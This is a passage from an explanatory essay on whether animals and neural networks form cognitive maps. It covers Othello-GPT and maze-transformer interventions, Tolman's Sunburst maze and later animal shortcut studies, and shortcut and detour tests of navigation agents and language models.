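In a transformer that Spies and colleagues nicknamed Stan, adding a connection to the internal map worked in 35% of cases, while removing one never worked. The removals failed because testing them required mazes with one more connection than those in Stan's training data, and Stan could not solve mazes with such long descriptions even without an intervention. Adding the same extra connection to the internal map, rather than to the description, could still work.

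Spies and colleagues nevertheless found that adding connections was generally more effective than removing them, and suggest that the transformers rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possible reason is that the input lists only the connections that exist. After a removal, later layers may still read the connection from the input, whereas the input contains nothing that conflicts with an added connection. Because the network could copy the connections from the input, the experiment shows that it uses a map but, by Li and colleagues' definition, did very little to learn it.

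### A board built from local rules

The edits to Othello-GPT's board succeed, but the most serious objection to the Othello work concerns how the network computes that board. In 2024, a group of student researchers in a programme run by Nanda examined this computation and concluded that the network probably uses a "bag of heuristics". One neuron implements roughly this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule can be wrong because B4 may already belong to the player who moves next, and other neurons then have to correct the error. The rule also does not carry over to other parts of the board, so the network has to learn similar rules separately for other rows and columns.

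*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* accepts that the network's representation of the board is causal and relevant to the task, but doubts that it is abstract or efficient. It compares the network's rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' movements by adding circles to circles, and notes that such rules could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

Later work supports much of this picture. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes one move legal, for example an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one's own. Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees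 barely harmed the network's predictions, while deleting the neurons harmed them badly.

Singh and colleagues also deleted only the neurons for a particular pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its former value in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made it legal, and in 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The deletion had more effect when the move depended on the deleted pattern, but even then the probability usually stayed above a tenth of its former value, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

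There are good reasons to think that a board assembled by heuristics still counts as a model of the board. One is that the architecture allows few alternatives. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game. This network has eight, so it has to work out the flips largely in parallel. One reader of the students' analysis also pointed out that even a tidy program for checking legal moves becomes a long series of local checks when it runs on a processor.

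How the network computes the board is a separate question from how it uses the board. A rat might work out its position from walls, smells and its own steps, each of them unreliable, and still have a single representation of where it is. The network's various rules can likewise produce a single representation if they write their results in a common form that later layers read the same way, whichever rule produced them. The linear edits are good evidence that they do, because one direction per square works across many games. The neurons that then detect legal moves are also local, but this matches the rule of the game, under which a move is legal if any one of several lines meets the condition.

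The 48-row table for the grid is also a collection of local facts, since its row for A and east has no bearing on its row for B and east, but it is still a map. Its advantage over Othello-GPT is that its rows are exact and complete. A collection of heuristics will tend to fail on cases it doesn't cover, and neither a low average error nor a successful edit shows which cases those are. Tests of whether Othello networks treat different move sequences that lead to the same board alike are more useful for finding them.

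So Othello-GPT has a model of the present board, and a much less compact model of how moves change it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly argues that structured representations coexist with cruder heuristics in language models generally. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) object that a decoded board is specific to one game and leaves out the process that generates the moves. They instead infer from the network's attention which moves depend on which, and find that illegal predictions tend to occur where this structure is unclear. This finding is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments in which researchers edited the network's representation of the board.

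### Stimulating place cells

The closest experiment in animals is in Robinson and colleagues' *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020). They trained mice to run along a virtual track and lick for a reward at a particular location. They recorded from the hippocampus to find place cells, then used light to activate a few chosen cells. When they activated cells for the reward location while the mouse was elsewhere, the mouse tended to lick as if it had arrived.

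This was important because most earlier evidence for place cells was correlational. The effect was a bias rather than a complete change of behaviour, which is unsurprising because the mouse could still see the track and its other place cells presumably still signalled its true position. Unedited activity in Othello-GPT can undo an edit in a similar way.

The experiment is nevertheless a weaker test of a map than the Othello edits. Licking is a single response that the mouse had performed many times while those cells were firing, so a learned link from the cells to licking could explain the result without any representation of how the reward location relates to other places. A stronger test would activate the cells for a place where the mouse had never been rewarded and check whether it then turned in the direction that leads from there to the goal.

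### Exploited structure and the reader of the map

A structural correspondence exists when a relation between internal items matches a relation between things in the world, as when the codes for neighbouring places lie close together. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that such a correspondence matters to representation only if the system exploits it. Later processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal items, and this must help explain how the system succeeds at its task.

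Suppose a network's codes for the sixteen places on the grid form a square, but later layers use each code only to look up the legal moves at that place. Shuffling the codes among the places and adjusting the lookup to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The square would correspond to the grid, but the network would not be using that correspondence. If the network instead subtracted the code for A from the code for P to find the way from A to P, it would be using the arrangement of the codes.

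Othello-GPT may be more like the lookup. When *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reduces the probe directions for all the squares to two dimensions, they form a grid with neighbouring squares next to each other. But even an untrained network gives a jumbled version of this pattern, and the paper leaves open whether and how the network exploits the layout. The edits don't test this, because they change what is on a square without changing how the codes for different squares are arranged. Shea also allows representation by exploited correlation alone, and on that basis the network represents the contents of each square whether or not it uses the layout.

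Guest and Martin raise a more basic objection in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?* Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for cake cannot include a cake, even a small one, among its ingredients. They argue that theories of cognitive maps break this rule. A paper map guides a traveller only because the traveller can read it. If the hippocampus contains a map, something must read it, and if that reader is as clever as the animal, the theory has explained nothing. They also argue that calling hippocampal activity a map adds only a label unless the theory specifies which computations use that activity. In practice, they say, the reader is often the scientist, who decodes position from the recordings and then credits the animal with the result.

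This is a fair criticism of decoding, where the experimenter's probe is the only known reader. Interventions answer part of it. After an edit, Othello-GPT runs without the probe, and its later layers produce moves that suit the new board. Singh and colleagues have identified some of the parts that read the board, each of which responds to a few squares in a line. An explanation built on many such simple readers avoids the regress because it doesn't need an intelligent one.

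Guest and Martin warn that a program's success doesn't rule out a hidden human contribution. Researchers made some contribution here by choosing the labels for the probes, and their first choice, black and white, didn't match the network's own encoding. But a bad choice of labels can fail, as black and white did with linear probes, and the edits test the choice against behaviour that the experimenter doesn't control.

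The answer also applies only to the task tested. Checking whether a move is legal takes little more than looking at a few squares. A cognitive map is supposed to help an animal plan a route, and Guest and Martin doubt that anyone has found the mechanism for that. In mice, stimulating place cells shows that something downstream responds to them, but not what it computes. The maze transformers produce routes, and editing the maze connections they represent changes those routes. Spies and colleagues traced how the first layer assembles these connections, but not how the later layers search them for a path.

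## Novel shortcuts and detours in animals

The third criterion is whether an animal can find routes it has not learned. A novel shortcut is a direct path between two familiar places that the animal has never taken. A detour is a different route to a known goal that the animal takes when its usual path is blocked.

Detours can require less knowledge than shortcuts. Suppose a traveller on the 4×4 grid usually goes from A to C the long way round, through E, I, J, K and G, but has also walked from J to F and from F to G. If a wall then blocks the way from J to K, the traveller can go through F using only moves it has made before, so a table of those moves is enough to find the detour. The shortcut through B is not in that table, so the traveller would need other knowledge to find it, such as coordinates.

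*Spatial inference without a cognitive map* (Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2021) describes a detour test from 1929, for which Hsiao built a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to the same food box. The short and medium paths shared a stretch. After the rats had learned to take the shortest path open to them, Hsiao blocked the shared stretch. The rats ran into the block on the short path, backed out, and overwhelmingly chose the long path, as if they understood that the medium one would lead to the same block. Tolman and Honzik repeated the result with more rats in 1930. But a rat could solve this problem without knowing any distances or directions, by linking two associations, one from the medium path to the shared stretch and one from the shared stretch to the block.

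Novel shortcuts seemed harder to explain away. Many psychologists of the time thought that a rat in a maze learned a chain of responses to stimuli, which would include no response to a path the rat had never seen. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, gives the more modern reason that, to go straight from one place to another, an animal seems to need a single representation that contains both places, preserves the distance between them and works wherever the animal is.

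### The Sunburst maze

The most famous shortcut experiment is the Sunburst maze, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish published in 1946. According to *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026), the experimenters trained 56 female rats to cross a round platform and follow a long raised runway, with several right-angled turns, to food. The only light in the room was a desk lamp behind the food, pointing at the last stretch of the runway.

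After five complete runs, each rat found the runway blocked a short way beyond the platform and 18 new paths fanning out around it. Path 6 led very close to where the food had been. Each rat had one six-minute test, and its choice was the path it ran to the end.

Three rats made no choice. Nineteen of the other 53 (36%) chose path 6, and nine (17%) chose path 1, the outermost path on the side where the food had been. The experimenters excluded the six leftmost paths, which were shorter because the room was too small. Random choices among the remaining twelve would have put four or five rats on each. The experimenters concluded that the rats on path 6 had learned where the food was and inferred the shortest way to it.

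The scoring was generous because it excluded some paths, all of which led away from the food, and gave a second choice to any rat that ran down one. The rats took about three and a half minutes on average to choose, and every one tried the old runway first. Duvelle and Grieves find this hesitation hard to reconcile with a map that guides rapid inference, although O'Keefe and Nadel expected maps to be slower to use than routes.

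The best-known objection is that the rats could have walked towards the lamp. Tolman and his colleagues replied that the lamp's reflector blocked its direct light from the test paths, and that rats drawn to the light should also have chosen paths 5 and 7, which they rarely did. Later experiments give this reply some support. Moving the lamp seldom changed where rats went, and in one circular version most rats chose paths that led directly away from both the light and the food. However, people in virtual versions of the maze tended to follow the light. The original experiment never separated the lamp from the food, so nobody can rule out this explanation of its results.

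Path integration does not explain the rats' choices well either. A rat could have added up the stretches of the runway and remembered the result, but such sums are imprecise, so some rats should have chosen the paths next to path 6. They chose those paths less often than chance would predict.

### Eighty years of replications

Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people from 13 published studies, including the original. They classified each experiment by the kind of path its subjects chose most often, provided they chose it more often than chance, and counted ties as shortcuts.

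| Most popular choice | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| A path next to the blocked training path | 32% |
| No path above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no notable feature | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path that a light or other visual cue explains | 6% |

The 17% is eight experiments, and the seven besides the original support it only weakly. One tested only four rats, all blind. In another, by Harley, the shortcut was also one of the two paths next to the training path, and a second experiment in the same study didn't reproduce the preference. The rest tested people, whose choices depended heavily on where the light was.

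Many of the experiments changed the maze, so the figure is not a clean replication rate. Ritchie, for example, started the rats from the opposite side in the test. The strongest evidence against the original finding comes from two studies, by Gentry and colleagues and by Birch and Korn, which closely copied the original apparatus and training schedule and found no preference for the shortcut.

The popularity of the neighbouring paths suggests that many rats were repeating something like "leave the platform in this direction". In most versions, one neighbouring path is more likely than the other to meet the old runway beyond the block, but Duvelle and Grieves found no preference for it across all the experiments. This is evidence against the idea that the rats were taking a detour to rejoin the runway. In one study, even untrained rats favoured the neighbouring paths, so the shape of the maze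 may account for part of the effect.

No one knows why the original rats did so well. They had spent 18 days in another maze beforehand. They came from strains bred for good ("bright") or bad ("dull") performance in that maze, but the two strains took the shortcut about equally often. One speculation is that the rats headed for their home cages. A year later, Ritchie found that rats in the same laboratory used the cages to orient themselves, and that removing the cages changed their performance dramatically. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the Sunburst maze is a poor demonstration of a cognitive map, but they don't reject the wider theory, which also rests on other behaviour and on recordings from neurons.

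### Three simpler explanations

Even a reliable shortcut would not settle the matter. In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett listed three explanations that an experimenter has to exclude before crediting an animal with a map in the narrow sense of Tolman, O'Keefe and Nadel. Each has a counterpart in the traveller's shortcut from A to C through B:

1. The path was not new. The traveller may have gone through B before anyone was watching.
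2. The animal used path integration. The six moves of the long way add up to two steps east, so a traveller that remembers this sum can head directly for C.
3. The animal recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle. If there is a tower at C, and the traveller can see it from A, it only has to walk towards the tower.

Bennett reviewed claims about insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans and found none that excluded all three.

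In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees flew directly between two foraging sites along a route that was new to them, and concluded that they had a cognitive map. But the bees may have made the trip before, since they fly freely and only continuous tracking could have ruled this out. They also use path integration, and could perhaps have combined what they remembered of their flights to each site. The later evidence best fits a third explanation, that they used landmarks. Several groups tried to repeat the experiment, and either failed or succeeded only when bees at one site could see prominent landmarks at the other. A bee could then fly towards the landmarks and, once in familiar surroundings, find the food in its usual way.

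### Mice with two food sites

In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024) tested mice without landmarks. They built a circular arena 120 cm across with 100 holes in the floor, one of which held hidden food. They washed and turned the floor between trials so that the mice couldn't follow scent trails.

Mice that always entered by the same door learned to run almost straight to the food. When the experimenters moved the door to another side, the mice ignored the pictures on the walls and ran to the spot in the same direction and at the same distance from the new door as the food had been from the old one. Other mice learned the task in total darkness, so they were evidently relying on their own movements.

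For the shortcut test, eight mice learned to find food at site A over 18 trials, and then at site B over eight more trials. The experimenters then left both sites empty. Five mice went to B and from there to A. Two went to A first and then B, and one went from B back to the door and then to A.

Three of the five mice had sometimes run from A to B during training, because they checked the old site before going to the new one. For them the test reversed a path they had already taken, although the first of those earlier runs may have been a novel shortcut. The other two ran straight from B to A without having made the journey in either direction before. In a stricter version, a second group of eight mice entered from the opposite side in the test. They ran to the spot corresponding to B and then to the one corresponding to A, so nothing fixed in the room can have guided them.

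Krishnan and Cowan (2024), in *Navigation*, consider whether the mice had merely memorised sequences of movements. Such a sequence could take a mouse from the door to either site, but not from B straight to A. One reviewer of the preprint, *Shortcutting from self-motion signals*, called the evidence for a map conclusive.

The experiment does not exclude path integration, however, because path integration is how Xu and colleagues explain the result. If *v*(S→A) is the remembered distance and direction from the start to A, and *v*(S→B) the same for B, then

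*v*(B→A) = *v*(S→A) − *v*(S→B).

Suppose A is 70 cm forward and 30 cm to the left of the door, and B is 40 cm forward and 20 cm to the right. Subtracting B's position from A's gives the run from B to A, which is 30 cm forward and 50 cm to the left. The mice could find the route this way, so by Bennett's standard they haven't shown that they have a map.

Bouchekioua and colleagues also deny that combining vectors requires a map, and apply the idea to a harder case. In an experiment that Roberts, Cruz and Tremblay published in 2007, rats explored three arms of an enclosed plus-shaped maze, which ended in boxes 1, 2 and 3. Some of them then learned to run from box 2 to a fourth box. In the test, the experimenters put the rats in box 3, closed the arms and opened two new outer alleys. The rats that had run from box 2 to box 4 chose the alley that led to box 4, while a control group that had only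 eaten in box 4 did not. No single journey had connected boxes 3 and 4, so path integration over one journey could not have supplied the direction. Bouchekioua and colleagues propose that the rats added two stored vectors that shared a place:

*v*(3→4) = *v*(3→2) + *v*(2→4).

Whether path integration counts as a map depends on what the animal stores. In its simplest form, path integration tracks only the direction and distance back to the start. An animal that also remembers vectors from one starting point to several places has, in effect, coordinates for those places and can use them to work out shortcuts. Ten such vectors are enough for shortcuts between all 45 pairs of sites.

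It therefore seems reasonable to say that the mice had a small map, since they represented at least two places and the relation between them, and used that relation to leave their learned routes. This map almost by definition doesn't fit Bennett's narrower sense of the term, a powerful memory of landmarks, because the mice had no landmarks to remember. But it may have contained nothing about the ground between the sites, and a mouse that only subtracted vectors would run into any wall in the way.

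### Fruit bats in the wild

Xu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in natural conditions, where animals have reliable landmarks and more urgent reasons to use them. Two studies from July 2020 tracked Egyptian fruit bats, which fly out at night to feed at scattered fruit trees.

Toledo, Shohami and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats*, tracked 172 bats over four years, for a total of 3,449 bat-nights. Of 9,218 recorded flights, 397 were shortcuts between two places that the bat had previously reached only from elsewhere. Shohami (2021), in *How does the bat find the tree?*, reports that these shortcuts were as straight as other flights, and that one bat made a new shortcut more than five months after tracking began. But the dataset, *Cognitive map-based navigation in wild bats*, comes from bats that the researchers netted at fruit trees and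 cave entrances and then tagged, so a bat may have flown some of the "new" routes before it was tagged.

Harten, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world*, fitted 22 bat pups with GPS devices and recorded their flights for several months, starting with their first flight outdoors. The pups flew directly between parts of their range along routes they had never flown before.

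A later finding slightly weakens the claim that the shortcuts are novel. In *Mother bats facilitate pup navigation learning*, Goldshtein, Harten and Yovel (2022) found that mothers carry their pups to particular trees before the pups can fly, and that the pups' first solo flights go to the same trees along similar routes. A pup could therefore know a route before its first flight. This possibility matters less for shortcuts between trees that the pup later found alone.

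Miller points out that many of the shortcuts neither began nor ended at the roost, so the pups probably weren't relying on path integration. As the mice show, an animal could still combine stored vectors from the roost to each tree, but errors would build up over kilometres. Better evidence comes from bats that Harten and colleagues carried to completely unfamiliar places and released. These bats often flew straight home, although they had not flown the outward journey.

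Navigation by landmarks is the hardest explanation to exclude. Tel Aviv University's *Bats navigate just like humans* (2020) describes pups learning the city from conspicuous structures such as the Azrieli Towers. Shohami argues that simpler methods are unlikely to produce such straight flights, since a bat following a series of landmarks would probably zigzag. This is a good argument against that method, but a bat heading for one distant tower beside its destination would also fly straight.

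If the destination isn't beside a visible landmark, the bat has to know where it lies relative to the landmark, which is much closer to using a map. Harten and colleagues took drone footage along the bats' routes to find out what the bats could have seen. Miller still thinks distant beacons could explain some of the flights, but has little doubt that the bats have a detailed and flexible representation of their range. The bats are stronger evidence than Gould's bees or the Sunburst rats, because chance discovery and simple path integration explain so little of the bats' behavior.

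### What the test can prove

If an experimenter can exclude all three of Bennett's explanations, a shortcut shows that the animal has worked out how two places are related without having travelled directly between them, which it could not do from a memorised route alone. But the animal could take the same shortcut using a set of coordinates, vectors that link one landmark to the next, or something like a detailed chart. Miller therefore says that shortcuts set only a lower bound on how complex an animal's spatial representation is.

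A failure is even harder to interpret, because the subject may know the way but not take it. After a virtual Sunburst test by Wilson and Wilson, participants stood at the choice point and pointed to where the reward had been. The group that had taken the shortcut most often was no more accurate at pointing than the others. Participants drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze regardless of how well they had done in the test.

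Muir and Taube recorded from head-direction cells in four rats during 16 Sunburst tests. The rats chose the shortcut only once, although the cells' preferred directions had shifted by less than one degree on average since training. The rats' sense of direction was intact, so disorientation can't explain the failures. The recordings don't show whether the rats knew where the food was.

The test can also discourage the behaviour it is meant to detect. A shortcut has to be new to count as evidence, but new surroundings tend to make rodents explore or become anxious. In Birch and Korn's first experiment, 53% of the rats never settled on a path. Duvelle and Grieves add that changing the shape of an enclosure often changes how place cells fire, so a map from training may be of little use in a maze that looks very different.

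The same animal may pass in one area and fail in another. Miller cites evidence that elephants navigate flexibly in the core of their range but keep to fixed routes at its edges. *Wild cognition* describes chacma baboons and bearded capuchins that travel along networks of familiar routes. It treats such a network as a topological map, which represents how routes connect. A baboon with such a map could find a detour through any combination of paths it knew, yet never take a shortcut across unfamiliar ground.

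## Shortcut and detour tests on networks

A network can also take what looks like a novel shortcut without having a map. Bennett's three simpler explanations for animal shortcuts each have a counterpart in networks:

1. The training data contained the route or a close variant of it.
2. The answer follows from adding up the moves in the prompt.
3. A cue in the prompt gives the answer away.

Experimenters can rule out earlier experience much more easily in a network than in an animal, provided they train the network themselves. Nobody knew where Gould's bees had flown before the test, but an experimenter can search a training set for a route and remove it. Outsiders generally can't search the training data of commercial language models. Experimenters can also invent new place names for every prompt, so that the network can't have memorised a route from "aq" to "px". However, the network may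 still have learned a route of the same shape under other names.

Experimenters can leave the directions out of a network's prompt, or erase them from its internal activity partway through the calculation, whereas an animal can't switch off its sense of its own movement. Experimenters can also add walls, so that the sum of the moves points towards the goal but doesn't give a usable path.

Cues are easier to control in networks than in rats because a network receives only its input, whereas a rat may smell or see something the experimenter has overlooked. But the input can still contain unintended cues. For example, if the right answer is always the first place in the prompt, or always the most recent, a network can succeed by choosing that place. Experimenters can prevent this by varying where the answer appears, and can check for it by testing how well such simple rules do on the same questions.

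Networks are also easier to test repeatedly. A rat could take the Sunburst maze test only once, because its first attempt changed what it knew. A trained network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so experimenters can run thousands of first attempts and change one detail at a time.

### Random walks and shortest paths

Baumgartner and colleagues relied mainly on new names. They used the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters, and trained each network on a million 4×4 grids. Every place had a random two-letter name that changed from one grid to the next, and a walk looked like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". They compared three networks:

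- The random-walk network learned to continue random walks of 120 steps.
- The shortest-path network received a walk that visited all sixteen places exactly once, and learned to write out the shortest path between two of them.
- The hybrid network was the shortest-path network after further training, in which random walks of 10 to 50 steps replaced the complete tours.

One test of the random-walk network was loop completion. After "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the next place must be aa. The prompt never shows the step from dd to aa, so the network has to work out where it leads, much as the mice in Xu and colleagues' experiment had to work out the way from one food site to the other. The network was right every time, even when the loop passed through every place on the grid.

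The names are new, so the network can't have memorised the answer, but it could still find it by adding up the moves, since north cancels south and west cancels east. As with the mice, a network that did this could still have a small map if it also stored where the other places were. A bigger problem is that the answer is always the first name in the prompt, so a network could get it right by copying that name. Copying would have failed in training, where walks return to many different places, but loops that close somewhere other than the start would be a better test.

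Baumgartner and colleagues also tested the networks on 5×5 grids. The random-walk network scored 98.3% and the shortest-path network 3.6%, but the two scores come from different tasks. The random-walk network had to give one legal step and name the place it led to. It could often do this by copying an earlier step: if the walk had already gone east from "aq" to "px", then "EAST px" is a correct continuation whenever the walk returns to "aq". The shortest-path network had to write a whole path between opposite edges, with four steps in the same direction, one more than a shortest path on a 4×4 grid can have.

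The hybrid network scored 78% on those edge-to-edge paths, although Baumgartner and colleagues found that it worked the same way as the shortest-path network. So a network can do fairly well on the larger grid without the map-like representation that they attribute to the random-walk network. But the hybrid averaged only 42.2% over all paths on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids, and it did badly when the path was longer than any in its training data.

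The random-walk network's accuracy also depended on the length of the walk it had received. It was perfect after two or three steps, when the network strongly favoured reversing its last move. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, when the preference for reversing was disappearing. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a switch from a heuristic to a map. But a longer walk also gives the network more steps to copy, so this pattern alone can't show that a map took over.

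On its own task, the shortest-path network arguably faced a better shortcut test. A 4×4 grid has 24 connections between neighbouring places, and a walk that visits each place once uses only 15 of them. The shortest path often needs one of the other nine, which the network has to infer. It scored 100%. However, a 4×4 grid has only 552 such walks, so in a million examples each shape recurred well over a thousand times under different names. The network could have learned, for each shape, which positions in the walk to name. Baumgartner and colleagues held out some shapes for testing, but mirror images or near copies of these may have remained in the training data. The network also scored 0% on walks of any other length, which suggests that it had learned something quite specific to walks that cover the whole grid.

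### Erasing the directions

A linear probe on the random-walk network predicted a place's coordinates with an *R*² of 0.15 at layer 1, rising to about 0.93 at layer 8. The names changed every time, so the probe can't have learned which name went with which position.

The score is less impressive than it looks because a weighted sum of the moves can estimate position well without any network. If walks start at random places, adding up the moves gives only the displacement from an unknown start. But a different weighting gives the displacement from the walk's average position, which is close to the centre of the grid after a long random walk. For the last place on a 120-step walk, this sum would have an *R*² of roughly 0.9.

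In an intervention, Baumgartner and colleagues set the network's activity to zero at every past direction word from a chosen layer onward, leaving the place names and the latest direction intact. For two-step loops (there and back), accuracy was 65% when they erased the directions from layer 1 and 100% when they did so from layer 2. In layer 1, several attention heads looked back to the previous place, which is all that a reversal requires. For loops of four to twelve steps, accuracy was near zero when the erasure started in early layers but jumped to 100% when it started at layer 8 or later. In the shortest-path and hybrid networks, accuracy recovered gradually, and they still depended on the directions throughout.

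The near-zero accuracy in early layers is evidence that the network wasn't just copying the first name, since copying doesn't require the directions. The jump in accuracy at layer 8 shows that the network had already moved the information it needed out of the direction words. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the network had consolidated its movements into a self-sufficient map.

But the result doesn't show what form the information took. The activity at the place names could have contained coordinates for the whole grid by layer 8. Or the network could have added up the moves, found the matching name and stored only that answer at the latest direction word. In either case, erasing the earlier directions wouldn't hurt performance. The contrast with the other two networks is also hard to interpret, because they had to write whole paths rather than name one place.

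A more specific test would edit the coordinates of one place and check whether the network then predicts a different name. Baumgartner and colleagues did something similar with directions. They copied the layer 1 activity at a direction word in one prompt to the direction word in another. In 97.4% of trials the network's prediction followed the inserted direction, so later layers were combining a general instruction such as "east" with the layout in the second prompt.

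Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their results from a small network on a small grid may not hold for larger ones. They also didn't trace how the middle layers turn single steps into coordinates, or find out why the shortest-path network failed on unfamiliar grids.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

On an open grid, an agent can find a shortcut by adding up its past moves, but this is not enough when there are walls to get around. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate digital copies of real houses in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. The agents had no camera or touch sensor. At each step, an agent received the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point, and it could go forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop. Its only memory was the internal state of a recurrent network, a fixed-size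 vector that the network updates at every step.

The input supplied the result of path integration, so the agents didn't need to compute it, but they had to discover where the walls were. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, on a measure that counts a failure as zero and a success as the shortest possible length divided by the length travelled. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way had a path efficiency of only 46%, even when the experimenters told it which way to turn at each wall.

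Wijmans and colleagues also trained an agent in a single house with a fixed coordinate system, which made memorising possible. The agent learned the shortest paths there and succeeded every time, but it never succeeded in other houses.

The main experiment resembles one by Menzel in 1973, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around while hiding food. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's path. Wijmans and colleagues let one blind agent find its way from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second agent trained to use such memories. The second agent went from the same start to the same goal with 85.0% efficiency. It skipped the first agent's dead ends and sometimes crossed parts of the house that the first agent had never entered.

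The increase from 62.9% to 85.0% overstates what the memory contributed. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path, scored around 72%, about 13 points lower than those with a real memory. Like the agents with a real memory, they knew the direction of the goal and had learned what houses are generally like, so 13 points is a fairer estimate of the transplanted memory's value. The memory was equally useful for the return journey from the goal to the start, whereas a fixed list of actions would not be.

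A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the trained agent's memory. Its plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. The network only had to draw areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

Wijmans and colleagues found that the agents tended to forget excursions that looped back on themselves, which offers a simpler explanation for some of the shortcuts. A memory of the route without these loops would produce a shorter path, and the second agent could follow it in either direction. Such a memory wouldn't explain shortcuts through parts of the house that the first agent had never entered. The experiment is good evidence that the memory contained usable information about the space between start and goal, though perhaps only about a corridor around the route. Wijmans and colleagues didn't find convincing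 floor plans in the memories of agents with depth cameras, so networks that navigate well don't necessarily store a map that a decoder can read.

### Early tests of language models

General-purpose language models have to learn a new environment from the prompt. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4. They turned experiments on people into text, using six graphs that ranged from a few nodes in a line to dense clusters, and described the nodes as rooms, people or objects.

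In one story, a lobby leads through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, which holds 50. The shortcut version adds a door from the lobby to a new room 7, which leads directly to room 6. In a detour version, rooms 7 and 8 lead to room 6 and the usual door to the money is blocked. The task is to name the room to choose from the lobby. Averaged over different graphs and types of place, GPT-4 scored 0.56 out of 1 on shortcuts and 0.55 on detours of this kind.

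These scores are hard to interpret. The prompt states where the shortcut leads, whereas the rats in the Sunburst maze had to infer it. Room 7 is the intended answer to both questions, so a model that always chose the newest door would get both right. In the shortcut version, room 2 still leads to the 50 dollars, so choosing it is also a defensible answer to a question about money.

The models failed more clearly on the clustered graphs. They could correctly list which places were connected, but when they had to find a path, they invented connections, went in loops or took needlessly long routes, sometimes between adjacent places. At its least random output setting, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away, and its success rate never exceeded 10% at other settings. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand cognitive maps.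 The correct lists suggest the narrower conclusion that the models had the connections but couldn't reliably search them.

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, used a test closer to the animal experiments. They gave models a walkthrough that reached a goal by detours, and the models then had to reach the goal by a shorter route that the walkthrough hadn't shown. On the same measure of path efficiency, GPT-4o scored 6.4% with first-person images and 26.6% with small text maps of its immediate surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% and 20.0%.

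The same two models were hardly better at retracing a route shown in the walkthrough. GPT-4o scored 6.6% with images and 27.5% with text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.4% and 26.5%. Retracing a route doesn't require a map, so whatever prevented the models from doing that could also explain why they failed to find shortcuts.

### Planning in writing

Results for models from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of present ability, because newer models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such reasoning already helped in CogEval, where telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on the room 7 type of shortcut from 0.56 to 1.00, though it didn't help when the shortcut was a teleportation portal.

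*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro on rearranging stacks of blocks. The models kept finding optimal plans for problems so large that conventional planning programs failed. The paper attributes this to how the models divided the problem. Each goal block requires clearing only the blocks above it, and the models worked through the stacks one at a time in their written reasoning.

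Working out a route in writing is real planning, but it doesn't show that the network contains a map. Suppose a model receives a list of all the connections on a 4×4 grid and has to get from A to P. It can write down the neighbours of A, then the neighbours of those places, and continue until P appears. Each step requires only finding the right lines in the prompt and copying them, and the model's written steps record which places it has already reached. Together, the prompt and these steps contain everything a map would. The network's internal activity might represent the whole grid or only the link it is copying at that moment, and the correct answer would be the same in either case.

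Some studies ask models to write out their maps. In *Theory of Space* (2026), models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 explored simulated rooms and wrote out a map after every turn. The researchers compared these maps with the true layout. GPT-5.2 often rotated until it found a door and then headed for it, and when it saw a door too early, it sometimes left part of the environment unexplored. A gap in the written map could therefore reflect poor exploration rather than an inability to represent space.

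*Thinking on Maps* (2025) gave agents an external memory. One agent, a Claude model, had to find the shortest route between two cafés in Paris. With only a record of its earlier dialogue, it chose a wrong path by favouring nearby landmarks, and its output stated that it had no distances to go by. Storing the places and their connections as an explicit graph fixed such failures. This gave the agent as a whole a map, but one stored outside the network.

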